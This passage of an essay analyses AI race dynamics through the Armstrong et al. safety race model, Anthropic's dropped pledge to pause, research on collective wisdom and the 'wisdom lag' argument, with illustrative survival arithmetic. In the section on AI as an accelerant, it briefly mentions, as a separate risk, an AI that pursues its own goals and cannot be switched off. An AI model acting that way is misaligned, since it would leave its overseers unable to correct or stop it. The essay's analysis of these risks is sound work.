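In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so a team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

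Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains *esd*/μ. It also makes its own AI less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *d*/*n*. The two balance when

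s = μ / (ne)

or at full safety, *s* = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. So does a low μ, which means that skill matters little compared with willingness to take risks.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the balance falls at

s = c / (1 + e(n − 1))

again with a maximum of 1. Weaker teams now take bigger risks to stay in the race.

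If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Call it Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. That is the most it can get by winning, and it gets (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win. The runner-up therefore gives up as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

or full safety if its lead is big enough. Two evenly matched rivals end up with almost none.

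The chance of disaster that follows from these formulas, with μ set at 1, is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

These percentages only illustrate the model and are not forecasts. They show why Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of information surprising. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but once teams know something, learning more can help a little. It does here when enmity is moderate, because a team that knows it has a comfortable lead can be more careful.

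This result complicates the case for making AI companies more open. Public rankings of AI systems show each developer how close its rivals are, and in the race model, a close race between known rivals is very dangerous. An agreement to slow down needs inspection, but the danger in the model comes from knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and an inspector could check a company's safeguards without telling competitors how good its next system is.

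The model greatly simplifies the race by assuming one prize, one moment of victory and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Actual companies release new systems every few months and may lose customers if their products go wrong. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model from the University of Chicago. It suggests that when there are few competitors, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then work on safety and capability together. Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the number of teams, but it casts doubt on the common idea that restricting computing power always makes AI safer. Limiting the number of competitors would also leave the technology in fewer hands, which is the first step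 in Bales's route to extreme concentration of power.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported that month in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor's headline was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy now relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

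This fits the trap well in one respect. The old promise depended on how dangerous the models were and how good their safeguards were. The new condition adds the position of Anthropic's rivals, which has no bearing on whether a particular model is safe. This condition is close to the formula *s* = Δ/*e*, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The old promise bound only Anthropic, so a pause would have left the company in the top right corner of the table, where it gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

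The case is weaker evidence for the rest of Schmachtenberger's argument. In a multipolar trap, all the competitors would prefer that everyone held back. Anthropic may well prefer that, but its change of policy doesn't show that its rivals do. If they think fast development is good for the world, they aren't trapped, and they would see a treaty as a loss. Anthropic also changed its own rule while it was among the leaders. Unlike the artistic rats, it wasn't eliminated by competition and replaced by a reckless rival.

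Another, plainer explanation is that a company with a lot to gain from continuing found a respectable reason to do so. This would fit Schmachtenberger's remark in the same conversation about how strongly motivated reasoning affects people in these races. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart if the incentives changed. Competition would look like the real obstacle if every leading developer came under an enforceable rule and Anthropic supported and followed it, but not if the company then found new reasons not to pause.

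Some restraint remained after the pledge ended. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), though no treaty required it. A short pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended one, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it does suggest narrowing the claim from "restraint is abandoned" to "restraint that requires a large sacrifice is abandoned".

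### Three dynamics under one name

So far, "competition" has covered at least two things. The laboratories in the game respond to incentives, while the rats die out through selection. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* points out that a prisoner's dilemma played once does not match Alexander's description of a trap. A player who refuses to make the sacrifice gets a lower payoff but doesn't disappear, and with only one round, conditions can't keep getting worse. Alexander's description requires selection, in which those who make the sacrifice multiply and the others die out.

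Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, separates three dynamics that Alexander treats as one: perverse incentives, races and evolutionary selection. He concluded that no single dynamic is common to all fourteen of Alexander's examples, though some examples combine all three. He prefers to treat Moloch as a single system that contains all three.

Schmachtenberger's examples divide in the same way. He describes a hunger agency whose budget depends on how many people it feeds. It may encourage fertilisers and pesticides that ruin the soil and kill pollinators, because nobody counts that damage. This is a perverse incentive, and it would exist even if the agency had no rivals. The nuclear arms race is a race in the strict sense, in which each side builds because the other does. The plough is a case of selection, since it would spread even if no farmer thought about his neighbours.

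The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better measure of success would help the hunger agency, but not two nuclear powers that already understand their situation. They need an agreement that each can check. Selection is harder still to remedy, because it can favor newcomers who haven't joined an agreement. If the present AI companies all agreed to be careful and a new one didn't, customers and investors might move to the new one, and the agreement would fail even though no company had broken it.

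All three dynamics make things worse, although nobody intends this and nobody can prevent it alone. This shared result doesn't show that they have a common cause, just as many diseases produce a fever without being one disease. Wilberg's "single system" reasonably describes the AI industry, where all three operate at once: investors reward growth, companies watch each other's releases, and the cautious may lose market share. But this is a weaker claim than Schmachtenberger's fifth premise requires.

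### Does the same dynamic produce the other risks?

Nuclear arsenals are his strongest example. Overfishing and climate change also fit fairly well, although a country that leaves others to cut emissions is avoiding a cost rather than racing anyone. A natural pandemic fits badly because competition doesn't cause a virus to jump from a bat to a human, though rivalry between governments may slow the response.

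Schmachtenberger says the underlying dynamic is "narrow goal achieving", and that economic growth, which Hagens suggests is the underlying problem, is a side effect of it. A narrow goal benefits a limited group of people, over a limited time, by a few measures. Someone who pursues one gains an advantage that makes others less secure, so they respond, and the economy grows although none of them was aiming for that. Later in the conversation, he describes the cause as human intelligence "unbound by wisdom".

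These versions cover more cases than competition does, including the hunger agency and the environmental damage under communism and feudalism, which he mentions himself. But nearly every harm people do is a side effect of somebody's limited goal, so it is hard to think of a disaster that would count against these versions. The competition version is better in this respect because it can be tested. It implies that harm should fall when rivals make an enforceable agreement, and that it should be lower where there is only one player.

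Critics also object that people have failed to coordinate throughout history, so these failures can't explain why the danger should be exceptional now. Schmachtenberger largely accepts the premise. He says societies were cutting down their forests and ruining their soil thousands of years ago, but could only destroy their own surroundings. A polar bear can't wreck the biosphere however strong it is, and neither could people until they had industry. The atomic bomb was the first thing that could destroy everything quickly.

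That is a good answer, but it changes what the argument is about. If competition has always been there and the danger has grown, the growth comes from technology. Competition would explain why people use a new power badly, and perhaps why they develop it so fast, but something constant can't be the whole cause of a change. Boyd's appeal to evolved appetites had the same problem. It is less serious here because competition and technology can multiply each other's effects, just as a feud between neighbours is much worse when both have explosives.

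### When restraint survives

History offers more hope for restraint than the plough story does, partly because the advantage in the first premise depends on circumstances. Hunting and herding peoples, for example, lived beside farmers for thousands of years in places too dry or too cold for crops. AI may also bring less advantage than its buyers expect, as its poor results on ordinary office work suggest. A race can start anyway, since competitors act on what they expect, but it may slow when the gains don't arrive.

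Rivals have also sometimes kept their agreements, and countries have cut or given up their nuclear weapons, without a world government. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and they did. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then took them apart.

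Other agreements failed in the way Schmachtenberger describes. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972, then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Detection explains part of the difference. A nuclear explosion in the open air spreads fallout that other countries can measure, whereas a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. In the two-player game, the chance of being caught was therefore high for open-air nuclear tests and low for biological weapons. This means the third premise is too strong. It would be more accurate to say that rivals rarely keep agreements they can't check.

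Schmachtenberger's own favourite exception is the Sabbath. Without a compulsory day of rest, people who worked seven days a week would get ahead, and eventually everyone else would have to do the same to keep up. Biblical law made breaking the Sabbath punishable by death, and he thinks this penalty was severe enough that communities would seldom need to impose it. The example shows that people can recognise a competitive trap and escape it, and that they may stay out of it for a very long time. But these communities had shared beliefs, and neighbours could easily see who was working, while AI companies in different countries have neither advantage.

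These cases don't show how often restraint succeeds, because people remember treaties and arms races but forget weapons that nobody bothered to build. An unbiased estimate would require listing dangerous technologies without regard to what happened to them, then counting how many were developed at full speed.

### AI as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger's last premise sets AI apart from other technologies. AI can help its owner design better drones and viruses, which a nuclear weapon can't do, and it can also help with propaganda, finance and the chips that run AI. The military calls a technology "dual use" if it has both civilian and military applications, and he calls AI "omni-use". For example, a system that searches chemical databases for new medicines can also search them for poisons. He therefore thinks of ordinary AI as an accelerant of all the other risks in the metacrisis rather than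 as a separate risk. He does count an AI that pursues its own goals and can't be switched off as a separate risk.

AI clearly has a broad range of uses, but the claim that it therefore "accelerates all the risks" is less certain, because a tool that helps everybody also helps people who make vaccines, monitor treaties or look for holes in software before criminals find them. Schmachtenberger lists many benefits, from cancer treatment to cleaner energy, but argues that companies and armies with narrow goals will decide what AI is mostly used for. Whether AI accelerates a given risk then depends on the balance between harmful and protective uses in that field, which he doesn't estimate. The trial of beginners in a biology laboratory found no significant help from AI models of mid-2025, which suggests that the acceleration may be uneven and come later in some fields than in others.

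His most detailed example is environmental. Many ore deposits are not quite worth mining. If AI makes mining more efficient, some become profitable and companies dig them up, so the efficiency leads to more damage instead of less. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that better steam engines led people to burn more coal.

Hagens supports the point by citing a 36% rise in energy efficiency and a 63% rise in energy use since 1990. If efficiency means output per unit of energy, output must have grown to about 2.2 times its 1990 level (1.36 × 1.63). World population grew by about half in the same period, and many poor countries became richer. Much of the extra demand would probably have come anyway, and meeting it without the efficiency gains would have taken more energy. The figures show that efficiency did not stop energy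 use from rising, but not that it caused the rise. Testing that would require comparing industries that became more efficient with similar ones that did not. The same comparison could be made between mines that adopt AI and mines that don't.

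## What collective wisdom means

Schmachtenberger blames the metacrisis on intelligence without wisdom, so the clarity of his diagnosis depends on how clearly he defines wisdom. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) work towards a definition in stages, starting with the kind of goal a group pursues.

### Narrow and wide goals

A narrow goal serves a few people for a short time, while a wide goal takes into account everyone it affects, including later generations and other species. Schmachtenberger gives the example of Facebook, which has to hold people's attention to sell advertising, with loneliness and polarisation as side effects. He thinks the same technology could have served a wider goal, such as connecting people who disagree about politics.

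Twenty-one minutes in, Hagens asks whether this is the difference between intelligence and wisdom. Schmachtenberger answers some forty minutes later that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, which even a slime mould has, while wisdom is "related to wholes and wholeness". He soon adds that no definition of wisdom is worth anything unless it includes restraint. Near the end he gives his most exact definition, that wisdom is the difference between what a group should actually do and what it would do if it weighted every measure it has identified as important and followed the result.

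He distrusts measures because any list of them leaves something out. War and addiction can raise GDP, and also measuring inequality and carbon emissions would still miss other kinds of damage. Pursuing only one value has the same problem, since someone who cares only about honesty would tell the Nazis at the door that there are Jews inside.

Taken literally, this version oddly implies that a group would have no wisdom at all if the best option by its measures happened to be the right one. He presumably means the ability to notice when the two differ. But then nobody could measure wisdom, since any measure would be one more item on the incomplete list. That would make it hard to support his claim that the world has too little wisdom.

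Two parts of his account are easier to check: how broad a group's aims are, and whether it holds back when those aims require it. Collective wisdom can therefore be defined as a group's capacity to choose good long-term aims and restrain itself when they require it, as distinct from its skill at achieving whatever aims it has.

Schmachtenberger thinks this capacity comes more easily to small groups, where everyone knows everyone and people feel the harm they do. Larger societies need rules, which he regards as different from wisdom. But size may matter less than he suggests, because his favourite example, the Sabbath, is itself a rule, and he grants that small societies hunted some species to extinction.

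### Wisdom in one person

The word "good" in the definition needs explaining, and psychologists have tried to explain it for individuals. Igor Grossmann and other wisdom researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to settle their disagreements, and published a common model in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). In this model, wisdom combines moral aims with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In *The Science of Wisdom*, a podcast episode about the model, Grossmann names three such aims: balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing truth, and orienting oneself towards shared humanity. For example, a woman settling a quarrel with her brother over an inheritance would ask what he had seen that she had missed, and look for a division they could both accept.

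This is close to Schmachtenberger's view. His wide goals resemble the model's moral aims, and his warning about measures resembles an awareness of the limits of one's own view. But "shared humanity" leaves out other species, and the model doesn't single out restraint. Some critics found its account of morality vague, and Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues tried to clarify it in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (2020).

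Wisdom has proved harder to measure than to define. In the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm, people think aloud about a problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately, and researchers score their answers for knowledge, attention to context, tolerance of other values and a grasp of uncertainty. Questionnaires are quicker. On the 39-statement Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, for example, agreeing that "ignorance is bliss" lowers a person's score. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people may give the answers that make them look good.

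The measures agree poorly. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, report that correlations between them tend to be no larger than 0.30, so one measure usually explains at most about 9% of the variation in another. Depending on the measure, studies have found that older people are wiser, less wise or no different, or that wisdom peaks or dips in middle age. Nobody has an independent list of wise people to check the measures against. Glück and Weststrate still think that each measure captures a real part of wisdom, just as each blind man in the Indian story touches a different part of an elephant.

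*Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the idea that wisdom is a single trait. The researchers followed 499 North American adults for a year and asked how they had dealt with bad experiences. The study covered four features of wise thinking: intellectual humility, recognising uncertainty and change, taking other people's perspectives and looking for compromise. The features were related but did not behave like expressions of one underlying trait, and were less stable over time than personality or well-being.

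The research is still useful. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate review evidence that links such thinking to cooperation and reduced polarisation, and they see progress in measuring wisdom with questions about particular situations. But if wisdom isn't a single quantity even in one person, it is unlikely to be one in a whole society, which is a problem for the claim that wisdom grows more slowly than technology.

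### What a capable group can lack

Psychologists have also looked for abilities that belong to groups. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) defines *collective intelligence* as a group's ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. Its examples include juries, prediction markets and a flock of birds choosing which way to migrate. As the flock example shows, this ability has little to do with choosing good aims.

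Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups have something like an individual's general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010), they report two studies in which 699 people worked in groups of two to five. A single factor, which they called *c*, explained how well a group did across many kinds of task. It was not strongly correlated with the members' average intelligence or with that of the most intelligent member.

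Later work has complicated this finding. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, disputed it, arguing that there was not yet enough evidence for such a factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40), which means that *c* explains about 7% of the variation in performance. Fewer than half of the groups came from studies that controlled for the members' own intelligence. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed 1,356 groups and concluded that collective intelligence has three components: memory, attention and reasoning.

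*High-performing teams* describes a review by Graf-Drasch and others which found that a single factor of group ability applied only to well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles. Where a task involved conflict, mixed motives or planning, group ability had several dimensions. Choosing a society's aims involves all three, so even a very good score on puzzles might tell us little about how well a group would choose them.

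Some writers instead use "collective wisdom" to mean how well a group judges. If a thousand people guess the number of beans in a jar, the average is often closer than most of the guesses. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) calls this the wisdom of crowds and distinguishes it from what people achieve by working together. *Collective wisdom in polarized groups* uses "wisdom" in much this way. A group can be wise in this sense without having decided whether the question is worth answering.

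Collective intelligence can exist without wisdom. In 1921 a research team at General Motors stopped car engines from knocking by adding lead to petrol, which was a clever solution to a hard problem. Lead was already a known poison, and public health experts objected within a few years, but at least one country still sold leaded petrol until 2021.

Knowledge isn't enough for collective wisdom either. In July 2004 American officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans, and learned that many residents would have no way to leave. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, and officials still had no adequate plan to get those people out.

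European armies were very well coordinated in the summer of 1914. They moved millions of men by rail, largely on schedule, into a war that ruined several of the governments that had sent them.

*State capacity* means a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In 1958, China's government had enough of it to get much of the population to kill sparrows, because the birds ate grain. Sparrows also ate insects, which then multiplied and damaged crops. This contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions, although other farm policies contributed more. The campaign's aim was narrow in Schmachtenberger's sense, and the government had the capacity to achieve it.

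A wise group would still want all four capacities. A country that chose excellent aims would achieve few of them if it could not collect taxes.

### Does "wise" only mean "does what I approve of"?

In 2008 Judith Glück's team asked the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate wise people. Some of the nominees had been close to Jörg Haider, the province's right-wing nationalist governor, who had recently died. The researchers would never have called these people wise, but they began to wonder whether they were just projecting their own values.

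In *Wisdom and value orientations*, Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019) asked 160 Austrian students to fill in a survey of values, first for themselves and then as a very wise person would. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing students all expected a wise person to care a lot about the people close to them and about independence of thought. They disagreed more about the importance of equality and justice for everyone. On a scale where zero is the average importance of all the values, left-wing students rated this value 0.94 for themselves and 1.14 for the wise person, while right-wing students rated it −0.49 and 0.00.

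Both groups therefore imagined the wise person as more concerned with justice for all than they were, but the gap between left and right shrank only from 1.44 to 1.14. Only 23 students were right-wing, and the difference between their two ratings was not statistically significant. Still, the objection looks partly right, because people share some idea of wisdom but fill in much of the rest from their own politics, particularly on how wide a goal should be.

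A useful test of collective wisdom should therefore rely on marks that opponents can check without first agreeing on whether a decision was right. Four are suitable:

- *The group notices errors early.* Count the years between the first credible warning and a change of course. For leaded petrol, it took about half a century before rich countries began to phase it out.
- *It counts costs to outsiders.* See whether the people deciding estimated the harm to those with no say, such as foreigners and people not yet born. A flood wall that protects one town may send the water into the next.
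- *It keeps commitments under pressure.* A promise is tested only when keeping it becomes expensive.
- *It prefers decisions it can reverse.* On 1 August 1914 the German emperor wanted to send his army only against Russia, and his chief of staff told him that the plan could not be changed.

All four marks concern how a group decides rather than how its decisions turn out. Glück and Weststrate judge individuals in the same way. They would call behaviour wise even if it ended badly, just as aggressive behaviour is aggressive even if nobody gets hurt. An observer can therefore apply the marks soon after a decision, before hindsight makes people whose decisions turned out well look wise.

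Keeping commitments can conflict with being able to reverse decisions, because a promise that nobody can break is an irreversible decision. The best way to avoid this conflict is to state in advance what evidence would end the promise. By that standard, Anthropic's change to its pledge to pause counts against the company, because the new condition concerns its rivals' position rather than the danger of its models.

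A well-run smuggling gang could also show three of the marks. It would fail the one about outsiders, so most of the moral content is in that mark, and people will keep disagreeing about which outsiders count. Two people who disagree about whether farm animals matter can still agree on whether a ministry considered them, which narrows the objection but doesn't remove it. Schmachtenberger's warning about measures also applies. A government that set out to score well could commission impact studies and ignore them, so the marks are better used as evidence than as targets.

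### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of humanity acting wisely together. The sceptical explanation is that substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals were cheap, so governments gave up very little.

The dates support a more generous view. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the treaty in 1987, before measurements had established what caused the hole. At that point industry had no ready substitute for several major uses. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it once they looked likely. Substitutes therefore became available partly because of political action.

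The treaty also does well on the other criteria. Rich countries set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer ones pay for the change. In 2018 scientists detected emissions of a banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and within about two years the emissions had fallen sharply. Some of the substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

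But countries had little temptation to cheat. American estimates put the benefits of the cuts so far above the costs that the United States would have gained even by acting alone, whereas in a multipolar trap a country that acts alone loses. Restraint was weaker where substitutes were poor. American strawberry growers, who relied on the ozone-destroying fumigant methyl bromide, obtained exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 deadline. The treaty is good evidence that governments can notice and correct an error, but weak evidence that they will make large sacrifices for outsiders.

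### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. To see how much this proves, suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same each year and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is

(1 − p)⁸¹

which is 44% if *p* is 1%, 19% if it is 2% and 4% if it is 4%. The clean record is therefore fairly strong evidence against a risk of 4% a year, but it hardly distinguishes 1% from something far safer. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another century would be only 37%. The record may also flatter the world, because after a war that killed everyone there would be nobody left to do the sum.

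Particular episodes give better evidence, but it is mixed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites. After several days of argument, he chose a naval blockade, which he could tighten or lift. The following year, the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. This looks like collective wisdom, but the outcome may also have depended on luck. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Arkhipov could easily have been aboard another submarine in the group.

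In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He was right, but a safe system would not have depended on one officer's judgment.

In some wars, restraint rather than luck kept nuclear weapons from being used. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan without using them, although neither enemy had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Fear of how other powers would react probably contributed, but holding back while losing a war is still an example of keeping a commitment under pressure. The nuclear powers do worst on reversibility, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch and a leader may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

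### When the wise go unheard

Schmachtenberger argues that competition leaves cautious people with little influence. If so, a society could have many wise members but ignore them, and such a society may not be wise as a whole.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold and recommended waiting for warmer weather. Managers at the company and at NASA went ahead with the launch. A seal failed, and all seven people on board died. By the definition used here, the two organisations lacked collective wisdom, because they had no dependable way for their engineers' knowledge and good judgement to stop a launch.

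In 2003 engineers asked for pictures of possible damage to the wing of the space shuttle Columbia. Managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its way home. Investigators concluded that NASA had never properly fixed the organisational failures behind the Challenger disaster.

Since 1976, however, NASA has run a confidential scheme through which airline pilots and others report mistakes and near misses, with some protection from penalties. So the same agency could gather warnings well in one setting and dismiss them in another. This fits the argument in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* (Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes, 2020) that wisdom depends on people's surroundings as well as on the people themselves. Schmachtenberger asks whether to give wise people more power or powerful people more wisdom, and also mentions improving the larger bodies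 both belong to. The reporting scheme takes this last approach, because it works without anyone having to identify the wise pilots first.

The definition is harder to apply to a whole society that chooses well and then loses, like the buffalo hunters in Schmachtenberger's story of the plough. He calls it naive to reject a technology if doing so means having no influence on the future. The hunters could still count as wise, since the definition separates choosing good aims from achieving them. But if the group is all of humanity, a country that holds back while its rivals race ahead is in the same position as the Challenger engineers.

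## The argument that wisdom lags behind technology

*Wisdom lag* is the claim that collective wisdom grows more slowly than technological capability. If it is true, a society can be wiser than its ancestors and still be in more danger. Writers have made some version of the claim for at least a century, but they disagree about what is lagging. It might be the law, foresight, the supply of practical ideas or human nature.

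### Half a century of factory accidents

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the idea its classic form in 1922 and called it *cultural lag*. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from adaptive culture, the laws and customs people use to adjust to material things. When machines change, laws have to change too, but they usually change later, and until then people live under rules made for older conditions. *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, gives family life as an example. The move from farms to industry caused problems that lasted until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws developed.

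Ogburn's main example was injury at work. Accidents were fairly rare on farms and in small workshops, and an injured worker could sue a negligent employer. Machine industry made accidents common. Ogburn had no count of early accidents, so he estimated 3,500 deaths in 1870 by applying the death rate of his own day, about 1 a year for every 1,000 men in industrial work, to the 3.5 million men who did such work in 1870. He concluded that America had needed automatic compensation for injured workers since some time between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states did not have it until about 1915, so he put the lag at about half a century.

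The end of that period is documented, but the beginning is Ogburn's judgement, and it depends on how many deaths a reader thinks are too many. The law also adapted faster than the word "lag" suggests, but in the employers' favour. Courts in England and America had responded to industrial accidents by 1837 and 1841 respectively, when employers began to use new defences, such as that the injury was a fellow worker's fault. Germany passed a compensation law in the 1880s, about thirty years before most American states. Much of the American delay may therefore have come from who had influence over the law, rather than from institutions being naturally slow.

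### What is supposed to be lagging

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that foresight lags behind the reach of technology. Traditional morality dealt mostly with people who lived near one another at the same time. Modern technology can harm people on other continents and in later centuries, but its users can't predict its effects nearly that far ahead. Jonas advised giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. An obvious problem is that someone can make a pessimistic forecast about almost anything, including a vaccine.

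In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is usually slow and expensive. A city council in 1900 could easily have planned for the car, but nobody could foresee the smog and traffic jams. Sixty years later the problems were obvious, but homes, shops and jobs depended on driving.

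Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes both halves of the dilemma for AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). In 2023 and 2024, he thought a detailed safety law might well miss the most important risks, because nobody knew what form they would take. By June 2026 he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, but Congress can take several years to act. Even a very wise society would face this problem, because good values don't enable people to predict the future or stop them from coming to depend on a technology.

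Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, wrote about the lag in law, known as the *pacing problem*, in a 2011 book that he edited with two colleagues. He gave two reasons for it. Laws tend to assume that technology stands still, and legislatures, regulators and courts have themselves become slower. But the problem can get worse even if institutions work as fast as ever. Suppose a law takes *L* years to pass and the performance of a technology doubles every *D* years. When the law takes effect, performance is

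2^(L/D)

times what it was when legislators began. With a two-year delay and a technology that doubles every ten years, the factor is about 1.15. With AI time horizons that double every seven months, it is about 11.

The pacing problem mainly affects rules that describe a particular technology, such as a limit on the computing power used to train an AI model. A law that compensates workers for crushed hands still applies when the machines change. Slow lawmaking also has benefits, as Amodei acknowledges, because governments have grave powers and usually shouldn't use them hastily.

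In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), Thomas Homer-Dixon argues that as societies become more complex and change faster, they need more practical ideas for solving technical and social problems, and the supply doesn't always keep up. These ideas are closer to skill than to wisdom. For example, a government may not know how to run a pension system for an ageing population.

The biologist E. O. Wilson added human nature to the list when he said in a 2009 debate that humanity's real problem was its "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technology". People often repeat the remark, but it is a weak argument. Many of the institutions that deal with dangerous technology are modern. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, dates from 1957. Ogburn had considered much the same idea about emotions in 1922, under the heading of the cave man in the modern city.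 He answered that people can adapt their culture to their nature. For instance, someone who no longer hunts can exercise in a gym.

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the broadest version of the argument in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he traced many modern dangers to people having become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Toby Ord builds *The Precipice* around the same imbalance and dates the period of danger from the first atomic test in 1945. Amodei opens *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough for it.

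This is a doubt about readiness, which is a weaker claim than saying that wisdom grows more slowly than technology. The metaphor of adolescence is also too reassuring, because teenagers' brains mature whether or not they try, and nobody has found a similar process in civilisations.

### The argument in five steps

As a list of premises and a conclusion, Sagan's version runs roughly as follows:

1. Technological capability grows quickly.
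2. Collective wisdom grows slowly.
3. The danger of catastrophe rises with the gap between them.
4. Nothing closes the gap by default.
5. So the danger keeps rising until technology slows down or wisdom grows faster.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it includes no date or probability, so it is equally compatible with a catastrophe in ten years or in ten thousand years.

The claim about capability holds for AI on most measures, but less well for technology in general. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s, and the most powerful bomb ever exploded dates from 1961. The argument therefore has to be about particular technologies, and the gap may be growing for some and shrinking for others.

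### The arithmetic of survival

As with nuclear war, a constant 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation leaves about a 37% chance of getting through a century. Over a long enough period, that chance falls towards zero. Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% but falls by 5% of its value each year, to 0.95% in the second year, 0.9025% in the third and so on. The chance of surviving indefinitely is

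(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.0095) × (1 − 0.009025) × …

which comes to about 82%.

When the yearly risks are small, the chance of survival is about e^(−*R*), where *R* is the sum of those risks. For a steadily falling risk, *R* is the starting risk divided by the rate of decline. Here *R* is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so the chance of survival is about e^(−0.2), or 0.82.

The table adds two more cases. All of these numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

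| Risk in the first year | Change each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | Falls by 5% | 82% | 82% |
| 5% | Falls by 5% | 37% | 36% |
| 0.1% | Rises by 5% | 7% | 0% |

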